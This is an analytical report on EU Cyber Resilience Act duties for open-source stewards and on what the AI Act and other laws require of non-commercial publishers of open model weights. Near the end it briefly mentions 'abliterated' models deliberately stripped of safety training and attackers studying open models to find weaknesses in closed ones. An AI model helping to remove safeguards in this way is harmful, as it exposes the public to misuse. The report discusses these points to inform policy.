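Article 24(3) applies different duties to exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. For exploited vulnerabilities, it refers only to Article 14(1), the duty to notify the authorities. It refers to Article 14(8), the duty to warn users, only for severe incidents that affect the steward's own systems. On the plain wording, then, a steward has to warn users about a break-in on its build server but not about an exploited flaw in the software.

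OpenSSF reads the duty more broadly and lists Article 14(8) for both cases. The European Commission's March draft similarly says that a steward that provides engineers must, where appropriate, inform all users of an exploited vulnerability, and must contact affected users directly if it has a direct relationship with them.

A court that looked mainly at the text would probably take the narrower view, because the negotiators attached Article 14(8) to one sentence and left it out of the other, and non-binding guidance can't add a duty that the law lacks. The wider reading gives a better result, though. It would be odd to make a foundation tell ENISA that criminals are using a flaw in its software but let it say nothing to the people under attack.

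The practical difference may be small, because developers who fix an exploited flaw normally publish the fix with a warning, and the policy under Article 24(1) has to promote such sharing anyway.

### The reporting clock

A steward that has to report does so in three steps.

| Step | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
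| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

The early warning can be very short, but for an incident it must at least state whether the sender suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The 72-hour notification adds general information about what happened, how the organisation has responded and what users can do. The final report describes the severity and impact. It also gives details of the fix for a vulnerability, or the likely cause and protective measures for an incident.

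The final report on a vulnerability isn't due until two weeks after a fix or another way to protect users is available, even if that takes volunteers six months. This suits open-source projects, which often can't promise a date for a fix.

A steward's reporting duties depend on when it becomes aware of a problem. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, describes the Commission's test for awareness as an initial assessment that reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. An odd entry in a server log would not usually be enough. The reporting website doesn't record when an organisation became aware, so the organisation has to be able to prove this from its own records. OpenSSF advises stewards to keep the reports they receive, their internal assessments and the notifications they send.

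Article 14 sets the notification deadlines in paragraphs 2 and 4, but Article 24(3) refers only to paragraphs 1, 3 and 8. A steward could therefore argue that it must notify but has no deadline. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) applies the same deadlines to stewards as to manufacturers. This is probably right, since paragraphs 2 and 4 only spell out how to make the notifications that paragraphs 1 and 3 require.

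Reports go through the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA runs. A national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA normally receive each report at the same time. The CSIRT passes it on to its counterparts in other EU countries where the software is available, and gives the market surveillance authorities the information they need for enforcement. In exceptional circumstances, the CSIRT can hold a report back for security reasons, for example while the people who found the flaw are still coordinating its disclosure.

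An organisation reports to the CSIRT of the EU country where it mainly takes decisions about the security of its products. If it has no base in the EU, it reports in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its main importer, then of its main distributor, and finally in the country with the most users. A foundation in the United States that gives software away will often have no representative, importer or distributor, so it will have to work out which EU country has the most users. If it doesn't track downloads, it may have to guess, although the law only requires it to use the information it has.

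### When the duties start

Manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026. Stewards' reporting duties start on 11 December 2027, together with the rest of Article 24.

Sources disagree about when stewards must start reporting. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a vendor's guide, says they must report from September 2026 because Article 24(3) refers to Article 14, which already applies. ENISA's October 2026 answers give the December 2027 date, based on Article 71(2), which sets the Act's dates of application. ENISA has the better argument, because the early start covers Article 14, which is addressed to manufacturers, while a steward's duty to report comes from Article 24. No steward has had to file a report yet, and every account of how the duties work in practice is a prediction.

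### How a steward compares with a manufacturer

Unlike a manufacturer, a steward does not have to show that a product is secure before it is sold or keep it secure for years afterwards.

| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Must assess the product's cybersecurity risks | No duty |
| Technical file | Must prepare one and keep it for at least ten years, or for the support period if that is longer | Must document only its cybersecurity policy |
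| Support period | Must handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less | No minimum |
| CE marking | Must apply it | May not apply it |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | Must report all that it becomes aware of | Must report to the extent that it is involved in development |
| Severe incidents | Must report all that it becomes aware of | Must report to the extent that they affect systems it provides for development |
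| Start of reporting | 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2027 |
| Closing down | Must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, users in advance | No duty |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The support period probably accounts for the largest difference in cost between manufacturers and stewards. Orrick lists the five-year minimum among the main points of the Commission's final guidance for manufacturers. A steward can stop supporting a project at any time, and OpenSSF notes that it may then no longer be the project's steward. OpenSSF advises departing stewards to tell the project and others affected, but Article 24 doesn't require this.

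A manufacturer that goes out of business has to warn its users, but a foundation can abandon a component used in thousands of products without telling anyone. This omission is strange because giving notice costs almost nothing, unlike maintaining a library for five years, which nobody could sensibly require of a charity without money.

### Orders but no fines

The authorities that supervise manufacturers also supervise stewards. Under Article 52, which OpenSSF reproduces, an authority that finds a steward in breach of Article 24 "shall require" it to take all appropriate corrective action. For example, the authority can order a foundation to write a missing policy, or to file a missed report and change its procedures to prevent another miss.

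If the foundation still does nothing, the authority can't fine it. The European Union's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024) exempts "any infringement of this Regulation by open-source software stewards" from its fines (Article 64(10)). Other organisations face three levels of fines. The highest is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, for breaching the essential security requirements or the duties in Articles 13 and 14. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for various other breaches, and €5 million or 1% for misleading answers to the authorities.

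As first published, the exemption covered the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of Article 64 but not the €15 million fine in paragraph 2, which applies to breaches of Article 14. Stewards' reporting duties come from Article 14, so an authority could have argued that a foundation faced the highest fine in the Act for missing a report.

The original wording of Article 64(10) was almost certainly a mistake. The provision also protects small manufacturers that miss the 24-hour deadline in Article 14, but the fine for missing it is in paragraph 2, so the original wording would not have protected them. Recital 120 confirms that the EU wanted no administrative fines for stewards. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025), published on 2 July 2025, changed "paragraphs 3 to 9" to "paragraphs 2 to 9". Stewards had no duties yet, so the error led to no fines.

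Stewards are exempt from administrative fines, and under Recital 120 member states "should not" impose other financial penalties on them either. A recital isn't binding by itself, but a government that ignored this one would have trouble defending the penalty in court. Member states can still impose non-financial penalties, such as a public reprimand, because Article 64(1) requires them to lay down penalties for breaches of the Act.

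The literal wording of the exemption is also too broad. For a company that is both a manufacturer and a steward, "any infringement" could include selling an insecure product. An authority would be very unlikely to accept that reading, because the exemption only makes sense if it applies product by product, as the two roles do.

Authorities have some options when a steward won't cooperate. If it fails to warn users when it should, the CSIRT can warn them itself under Article 14(8). A market surveillance authority can also turn to the companies that sell products containing the software, and can fine them if they breach their own duties.

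### Voluntary reports and attestations

A steward can also tell the authorities about problems that it has no duty to report. Article 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the official text of the CRA, lets anyone notify a CSIRT or ENISA of a vulnerability, a threat, an incident or a near miss. The authorities must keep the information confidential, and they may deal with compulsory reports first.

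The EU has tried to avoid penalising anyone for sending such a report. Under Article 15(5), a voluntary report can't create duties that the sender wouldn't otherwise have had, although the police can still investigate crimes. Under Article 17(4), the mere act of notifying, whether voluntary or compulsory, doesn't increase anyone's liability. A foundation that reports a flaw may still be liable for something it did before the report.

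Voluntary reports matter most for stewards without engineers. The Commission's draft guidance describes a steward that gives only non-technical support and learns from a researcher that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Under the draft, the steward has no duty to notify ENISA, but it should tell the software's maintainers, and either the steward or the maintainers should consider a voluntary report. For now, they would have to contact a CSIRT or ENISA another way, because the reporting platform handles only compulsory reports. ENISA has given no date for adding voluntary ones.

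Article 25 allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes, which would check free software against the Act's requirements. The programmes are meant to let manufacturers rely on shared results instead of each checking the same component. An attestation would not replace the CE marking on a manufacturer's own product.

Open-source organisations want the programmes to stay optional in practice as well as in law. The Eclipse Foundation's *ORC's Joint Statement* asks for several levels of attestation, so that each project can choose one it can manage, and for protection against indirect pressure on small projects. The worry is reasonable, since a large customer could easily require an attestation before using a component.

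OpenSSF argues that stewards should never vouch for a project's compliance themselves. An attestation implies that the signer has assessed the risk and stands behind the result, so a steward that signed one could take on responsibility that the law gives to manufacturers. Article 24 does not require stewards to sign attestations. Manufacturers that want this assurance would do better to pay an independent assessor than to ask the steward for it.

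### Attackers break into a build server

Suppose a nonprofit foundation in Belgium is the steward of a free compression library that several router makers build into their products. The foundation runs the project's code repository and its build server, which turns source code into installable packages. It employs no programmers, and volunteers maintain the library.

At 9:00 on Monday 6 March 2028, the foundation's administrator notices a login to the build server that nobody can explain. By 15:00 she has compared the latest package with the source code and found that someone added a back door, which would let an attacker into any system that runs the package. This discovery makes the foundation "aware" of a severe incident, which the login alone probably did not, so the time limit for reporting runs from 15:00.

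The foundation has to report the attack because it provides the build server for the library's development and the attack has put malicious code into the product. Recital 68 gives almost the same example of a severe incident, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates.

By 15:00 on Tuesday, the foundation must send an early warning through the platform to the Belgian CSIRT and ENISA, stating that it suspects a malicious act. By 15:00 on Thursday, it must follow up with a notification that gives an initial assessment, the steps it has taken (perhaps taking the server offline and removing the package) and the steps users can take, such as going back to the previous version. If it sends this notification on Thursday 9 March, the final report is due by 9 April. That report should describe how serious the attack was, how the attacker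 probably got in and what the foundation has changed.

The foundation must also warn users under Article 14(8). The warning should be timely, but the article sets no deadline in hours. The foundation doesn't know who downloaded the package, and the Commission's draft allows a general announcement in such cases. It could therefore publish a notice on the project's page and email its mailing list. The router makers are responsible for their own products. If one of them shipped the altered package and then learns that attackers have used the back door, it must file its own report by a separate deadline.

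If the foundation sends its early warning on Friday instead of Tuesday, the market surveillance authority can order it to improve its procedures but can't fine it. A large router maker that reported equally late could be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its turnover. The volunteers have no duty to report.

If the attackers had instead broken into the server behind the foundation's donation page, the foundation would have nothing to report under the CRA, though it might under data protection law. If they had left the foundation's systems alone and exploited an ordinary bug in the library, it would again have nothing to report, because it isn't involved in development. If it employed one of the library's maintainers, it would have to notify the authorities of the exploited bug. Whether it also had to warn users would depend on how Article 14(8) is read, which is disputed.

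A harder case is an attacker who spends months winning the volunteers' trust and then submits malicious code through the normal process. Nobody has broken into the foundation's repository, which has stored and distributed the code as designed. An authority could say the incident affected the repository because malicious code reached users through it. The foundation could answer that the attack was on the project's people, not its systems. Article 24(3) doesn't settle the point. The safest course would be to report the attack anyway, since under Article 17(4) the report itself can't add to the foundation's liability.

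## What duties do non-commercial AI releasers already have?

From December 2027, a foundation that sustains free software will have a steward's duties under the CRA. A separate EU law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), covers AI models. It has several exemptions for research and open source but no steward role.

The AI Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a working application, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. Weights posted for download normally count as a model, which limits the exemptions a university can use, because some cover only systems.

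### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendments postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also ease some rules for small and medium-sized companies, but add no relief for universities or nonprofits as such. The research exclusions, the open-source exemptions and the duties for the most capable models are unchanged.

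Two of the changes could still affect a non-commercial publisher. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer can break the ban without intending such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Under recital 12, the corrections authorities can expect after release depend on how the developer distributed the system, including whether the release was open source. The ban covers systems, so it matters more to a university that publishes a ready-to-use image generator than to one that publishes only weights.

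The other change is to Article 25(4), which requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker what information, technical access and help the maker will get. Publishers of free components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The omnibus keeps these rules and adds fines for breaches. So if a company builds Apertus into a recruitment tool, the Swiss universities might owe a written agreement to a company they have never heard of. The wording allows this, although it is hard to believe that lawmakers wanted it, and an authority would probably pursue the recruitment company instead.

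### How far the research exclusions go

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until someone places the model on the market or puts it into service. The Swiss team could therefore train Apertus for years without any duties under the Act, but the exemption does not cover releasing it. *Recital 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the lawmakers' reasons for the exemption, which include respect for freedom of science.

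Article 2(6) could also help after release, because it excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apertus would have trouble meeting that test, since a canton and a newsroom already use it for everyday work. Ai2's Olmicro, a research tool, is more likely to meet it. But Article 2(6) does not settle whether the developer's purpose is enough when anyone can download the model and use it for something else.

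artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use. The Act has no matching definition for a model, so it is unclear how anyone puts bare weights into service, for research or otherwise.

Recital 109 is more generous. It exempts people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models, even if research isn't their sole purpose, but encourages them to comply voluntarily. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, similarly describes models developed for research as fully or partly exempt. A university could reasonably cite recital 109 in its defence, but a recital can't create an exemption that the articles don't contain.

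### What an open licence changes

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the exclusion does not apply to systems that are high-risk, fall under the Article 5 bans, or have transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exclusion surprisingly limited.

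The first article in *Open Source and AI*, a series by the French open-source consultancy inno3, argues that Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act relieves nobody of any concrete duty, because the systems it excludes had none to begin with. This is nearly right, but Article 4 requires providers of all AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI, and Article 2(12) exempts some open-source developers from that duty. A university that publishes only weights can't rely on Article 2(12) anyway, because the exclusion covers only AI systems.

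For models, the relevant provision is Article 53. As the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, the provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- give information about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

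Under Article 53(2), an open model is exempt from the first two duties if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Osborne (2025) adds in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that a publisher outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there either.

Under the copyright policy, publishers must respect the rights that website owners have reserved against data mining. EU copyright law has a separate exception for scientific research, from which owners can't opt out, but it is unclear how much this helps a university that gives the trained model to everyone, including companies. For the summary, publishers must fill in the Commission's template, which covers the types and sources of content, how they collected it and the main web domains they copied from. A publisher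 like Ai2 that releases its training data already has most of this information.

A university whose licence restricts its model to research strengthens its case under Article 2(6) that the model is only for research, but it loses the open-source exemption in Article 53(2) because the licence no longer allows free use. Choosing Apache 2.0 would keep that exemption but weaken the Article 2(6) case.

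The two remaining duties have little to do with safety. A university could publish a thorough copyright policy and a full list of websites without testing whether its model helps people break into computers. If someone used the model for an attack, neither duty would require the university to report it.

### The compute thresholds

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are guidance for applying the Act's definition, not a separate rule. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, took roughly 2.2 × 10²² operations, well below the threshold. The largest Olmicro model has only 2.7 billion parameters, but it would reach the threshold at about 6.2 trillion training tokens.

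Above 10²⁵ operations, the systemic-risk threshold, an open licence brings no relief from Article 53. Article 55 also adds four duties, which Osborne summarises:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay
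- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Providers must also notify the Commission of such a model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if it is comparably capable.

The last duty in Article 55 fits open models badly. Protecting weights from theft makes sense before release, but there is little point once anyone can download them. The first three duties are much closer to what a safety regime for open releases would need, but they apply only above a threshold that most non-commercial models don't reach.

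Compute is also a poor guide to whether a retrained model deserves attention. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's extra training of GLM-5.2 probably took much less than that. If so, the laboratory has no duties under Chapter V, the part of the Act on general-purpose models, even though its models are close to the frontier.

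The other is the specialised scientific model, such as Evo 2. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, training took around 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twenty times the lower threshold. But Evo 2 produces DNA sequences, not language or pictures, and inno3 explains that a model limited to narrow tasks is not general-purpose, however much data it was trained on. If a model like this became dangerous, the duties in Chapter V probably wouldn't apply to its publisher.

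### Is a free release "placing on the market"?

Even for a general-purpose model, the AI Act's duties apply only if someone places the model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that this rule covers providers inside and outside the EU, including those in Switzerland. But "placing on the market" means supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for it. It is hard to say whether a university that gives away weights meets that test.

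There is a good case that releasing a model without monetising it isn't a commercial activity under the AI Act. The CRA also defines "making available on the market" as supply in the course of a commercial activity, and its recital 18 excludes free software that the publisher doesn't monetise. inno3 thinks that analyses of open source under the CRA appear to apply to the whole AI Act. It would be odd for the same words to mean different things in two EU product laws adopted in the same year. Still, the CRA's drafters added recitals 15 and 18 because "in the course of a commercial activity" was too vague on its own, and the AI Act has no equivalent for free models.

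However, recital 97 of the AI Act lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market. The Act's definition of a provider, which Osborne quotes, includes public authorities and any "other body", so a public institution isn't exempt merely because it is public. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, also accepts that nonprofits can act commercially, depending on how regularly they supply the product, what the product is like and what they intend. Apertus's non-commercial status is doubtful under that test, because the Swiss team releases new versions, allows businesses to use them and wants people to adopt them. K2 Horizon looks even more commercial, since companies such as AWS hosted it from the first day.

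Legal guides rarely address whether these duties apply to non-commercial releases. Osborne tells developers of open general-purpose models that they must have a copyright policy and a training-data summary, without suggesting an exemption for non-commercial ones. Orrick says the Act "often" applies to open-source projects. inno3's first article also treats the two duties as binding on open models generally, but the second article in its *Open Source and AI* series argues that placing on the market remains the main criterion. If that is right, a model that is never placed on the market brings no duties under the Act, whatever its licence.

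Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as inno3 reports them, putting a model on an open repository such as Hugging Face does not by itself monetise it, but selling hosting, fine-tuning or access may. This concerns whether an open model keeps the exemption in Article 53(2). A model that keeps the exemption may still be on the market, since a release can be commercial without bringing in money directly.

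Some unmonetised releases must count as commercial, or the exemption in Article 53(2) would help nobody. Under Recital 103, the exemption does not cover models that their publishers monetise. If every other free model were treated as not placed on the market, those models would have no duties to be exempt from. The exemption most likely benefits companies that give a model away for strategic reasons, such as winning over developers, without selling related products or services. On this reading, a university with no business interest in its model still falls outside the rules.

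That is probably the best reading of the text, though no court has confirmed it. A university would still be wise to write the copyright policy and the summary. They cost little compared with training a model, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. (For models that were on the market before August 2025, the duties themselves start only in August 2027, as the European Commission explains.)

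### Published but not marketed

The AI Act has no category for a model that its developer publishes without placing it on the market. The publisher either counts as a provider, with every duty that applies to a model of that size, or has no duties under Chapter V.

Suppose the Swiss team trained a successor to Apertus with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and gave it away. If the release were a commercial activity, the universities would have to do the same testing, risk management and incident reporting as a large AI company, and would need a representative in the EU. Otherwise they would have no duties, not even to write a copyright policy, although the danger to the public would be the same.

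According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act. But the recital is about providers, and the universities would argue that they aren't providers, so it may not rule out the second result. A court that cared most about the Act's purpose would probably find a way to include them. It could read "commercial activity" broadly, but that would also bring in many smaller releases that pose much less risk.

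inno3's second article proposes extending the concept of the steward beyond the CRA, but it gives no list of duties and doesn't discuss which AI publishers would qualify. It also needs correcting on one point. It describes high-risk systems as excluded if they have a suitable free licence, whereas Article 2(12) expressly keeps them in.

### Apertus 70B, test by test

Training Apertus 1.5 70B took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 71 times the Commission's 10²³ level for a general-purpose model and 71% of the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The 8-billion-parameter version, trained on 19 trillion tokens, took about 9 × 10²³ operations, so it is also a general-purpose model.

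The research exclusion in Article 2(6) probably doesn't apply to Apertus, because people already use it for ordinary work. The open-source exemption probably does, since the weights are public and the licence is Apache 2.0. The acceptable-use policy restricts what people may do with the model, which could count against the exemption. But the Commission's guidelines leave some room for narrow safety restrictions, and it would be perverse to add paperwork to a release because its publisher had tried to discourage misuse.

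The download page for the smaller model also asks for a username and an email address. Under recital 103, using personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability can count as monetisation. If the Swiss team uses the addresses only to tell people about corrected weights, it can reasonably argue that this is not monetisation, but it should not use them for marketing.

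It is still unclear whether the release was commercial. Only if it was do the universities need a copyright policy and a training-data summary and have to cooperate with the Commission. When they launched the first version in September 2025, they said they had developed it with the Act's transparency obligations in mind, so the uncertainty has probably changed little in practice. It could matter a great deal for a publisher less willing to cooperate.

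### Are weights software under the CRA?

If weights count as software, a university that maintains an open model could already be a steward, which would close part of the gap in the AI Act. The CRA defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". Weights are numbers that a program reads, so on a narrow view they are data, like the pictures in a video game. On a broader view, they determine what the program does more than its code does, so a definition that excluded them would omit the most important component.

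The AI Act doesn't settle whether a model is software or data. Its recital 102 refers to "software and data, including models". inno3 infers from the Act that a model consists of its architecture, its parameters and the code that runs it, which would make it partly software.

The EU has said more about how the two laws fit together for finished systems. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The omnibus repeats this rule in Article 42(3) of the AI Act. The rule saves manufacturers from proving cybersecurity compliance twice, but it doesn't help with model weights that nobody sells.

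The rules will most likely treat a model's code and its weights differently. Publishers usually release code with the weights, for loading the model or training it further, and that code is certainly software. If companies build it into their products and help to maintain it, the university that released it could be its steward. The university might then have to report attacks that exploit a bug in the loading code, but not criminals' use of the model to write malware.

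### Liability for defective products

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Apertus 1.5 and K2 Horizon were released too early to be covered, but the date will not exclude their successors.

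Article 2(2) of the directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, supply by nonprofits is in principle not commercial, and neither is putting software on an open repository. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data, except for a few purposes. inno3 considers this the strictest of the three laws because software must be both free of charge and non-commercial to be excluded. For a university, though, it is probably the most comfortable of the three, because it comes closest to settling who qualifies, which the AI Act leaves open.

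Whether model weights count as software matters little here. If they do, a non-commercial publisher can use the exclusion. If they are only information, they are not a product and the directive doesn't apply to them. A company that builds a free model into a product it sells is liable for the product's defects, including those that come from the model. A university that publishes a model can still face an ordinary negligence claim under national law.

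### American law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training Apertus took about 7% of the California threshold. All developers covered by SB 53 must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

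The lower tier comes closest in these laws to light duties of disclosure and incident response, but no known university or nonprofit release has reached it. Revenue is also a poor test of whether a publisher is non-commercial. Some large research universities take in far more than $500 million a year in fees, grants and hospital income, so a university could fall into the upper tier while earning nothing from its model.

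The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities from its definition of "large developer" to the extent that they were engaging in academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, with a $500 million revenue test. The amendments also rewrote the definition that contained the exemption, so a university can't safely rely on the June wording. Even that wording may not have covered releasing a model's weights for any company to use, which is less clearly academic research than training the model.

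Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026, a draft called the Great American AI Act proposed public safety frameworks for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to ArcaMax. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Part of the draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that varied with the developer's size, and quotes a sponsor who wanted to focus "only on the handful of companies" at the top.

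*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison mentions no special rule for open weights or nonprofits, but the main provisions would affect such releases quite differently.

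The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and would probably be the easiest to comply with. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. That timing, at least, is right for open weights, but a small institute might struggle to pay for the independent verification the bill relies on.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability extended to downloaded copies, a nonprofit could be liable for what its model did after a stranger altered it and ran it abroad. Few universities would publish a capable model on those terms. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

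The table lists each kind of publisher's duties under existing law. Where a duty depends on an unsettled question, the entry gives the condition.

| Releaser | AI Act, Chapter V | CRA | Product Liability Directive | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or nonprofit with an open general-purpose model below 10²⁵ operations, such as Apertus | Copyright policy and training-data summary if the release is commercial; otherwise nothing | Possibly a steward for the code; unclear for the weights | Excluded if supply is non-commercial | Nothing |
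| The same publisher with a model above 10²⁵ | All duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the release is commercial; otherwise nothing | As above | As above | Nothing up to 10²⁶; above that, transparency and incident reports, plus a risk plan if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Institute that lightly retrains a company's open model, such as Atria Dawn | Probably nothing | As above | As above | Probably nothing |
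| Nonprofit with a specialised scientific model, such as Evo 2 | Probably nothing | As above | As above | Nothing at present scale |
| Company that gives away a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ | Copyright policy and summary; also documentation if it monetises the model | Manufacturer of any software it monetises, possibly steward of the rest; unclear for weights | Covered if the supply is commercial and the weights count as software | Nothing |

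## Does the comparison between software and model weights hold?

Existing law places few or no safety duties on non-commercial model releases, and the CRA's steward role looks like a ready-made way to add some. Only the French consultancy inno3 appears to have publicly called for extending the role beyond the CRA, and its reasons concern legal consistency more than safety.

### Who wants to extend the role

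inno3 starts from the mismatch between the EU's three laws. The CRA's relief for open source depends on commercial activity, the AI Act's on the licence and on what the developer publishes, and the Product Liability Directive's on supply that is both free and non-commercial. One maintainer can therefore be exempt under one law and bound by another for the same piece of work. inno3 wants regulators to settle on a single meaning of "commercial activity". It also wants lawmakers to extend the steward concept, create a "compliance passport" that works across the laws, and treat companies that contribute to shared code differently from companies that sell software. Otherwise, it fears, companies will prefer to use open-source code without helping to write it, because contributing brings legal obligations and no legal benefit.

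That is an argument for relief from duties, whereas a steward tier for AI safety would mostly give duties to bodies that now have almost none. The two aims could be compatible, because a university might accept a short list of duties in return for certainty about its legal position. But inno3's argument doesn't show that extending the role would improve safety.

Other supporters of stewardship have software in mind. The Eclipse Foundation's *Europe Chooses Open Source* (2026) praises the European Commission's June 2026 open-source strategy for reinforcing the steward concept and welcomes a planned study of a common European framework for foundations. Tech Policy Press's *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source to the Test* mentions a proposed European steward organisation for digital public infrastructure. This organisation would be a new institution to look after software,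 not a legal category with duties attached.

Some proposals for AI resemble the steward role without using the word "steward". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a plan from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, to protect developers of lower-risk open models from liability when other people misuse them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend simplified evaluation and self-governance for releases well below the frontier. (They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.) Both plans base the rules on how risky the model is, whereas the CRA bases them on the kind of organisation.

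No one appears to have rejected the idea of an AI steward by name. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* comes closest, warning that "simply transplanting" open-source policy arguments to advanced models could undermine the specialised governance those models need. The think tank would instead let developers publish models more openly the better they can demonstrate safety, with AI safety institutes leading the work on risk thresholds.

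The steward role is also untried in software, since stewards have no duties until December 2027, and this is a reason for caution about extending it now. Tridgell (2025), a Cambridge doctoral researcher who studies open-source software governance, notes that the steward category was controversial even for software and that open-source projects had little past practice of "stewardship" to build on.

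### What carries over

Open models, like open-source software, create value for people who didn't pay for it. The Centre for Future Generations cites a Commission study which found that EU companies invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, and that this brought the European economy between €65 billion and €95 billion. Little of that value has to reach the people who maintain the code. Publishers of open models are in the same position, but their bills are much larger because training and running a frontier model costs vastly more than compiling and distributing software, as Tan and colleagues point out. This could justify very light duties, because a university that has spent its grant on computing has little left for compliance. But it also means that a modest safety test would add only a small fraction to the cost of a large model.

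Commercial users depend on both open-source software and open model weights. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications use the same few base models, an unfixed bias or weakness appears in all of them at once. If Apertus regularly mistranslates a legal term, the canton of Ticino's translation tool and any other product built on the model may well do so too. Similarly, a flaw in an encryption library affects all the routers that use it. In both cases, a partial solution is for someone at the source to receive reports and act on them.

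Only an organisation can be a steward, so many open-source projects don't have one. This is less of a problem for models, because an institution has nearly always paid for the computing. A volunteer who could write an important library in her spare time still couldn't train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch.

This is less true of modified models. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "abliterated" models, which someone has deliberately stripped of their safety training. An individual can make one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that an open model often passes through many hands in several countries, which makes it difficult to say who is accountable for what it does. A steward tier could reach the institution that published the original model but would miss many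 of the people who later modified it.

Information about flaws is worth sharing for models as well as software, sometimes with developers of other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A university that learns of such a weakness therefore has a reason to tell other developers, preferably in private at first.

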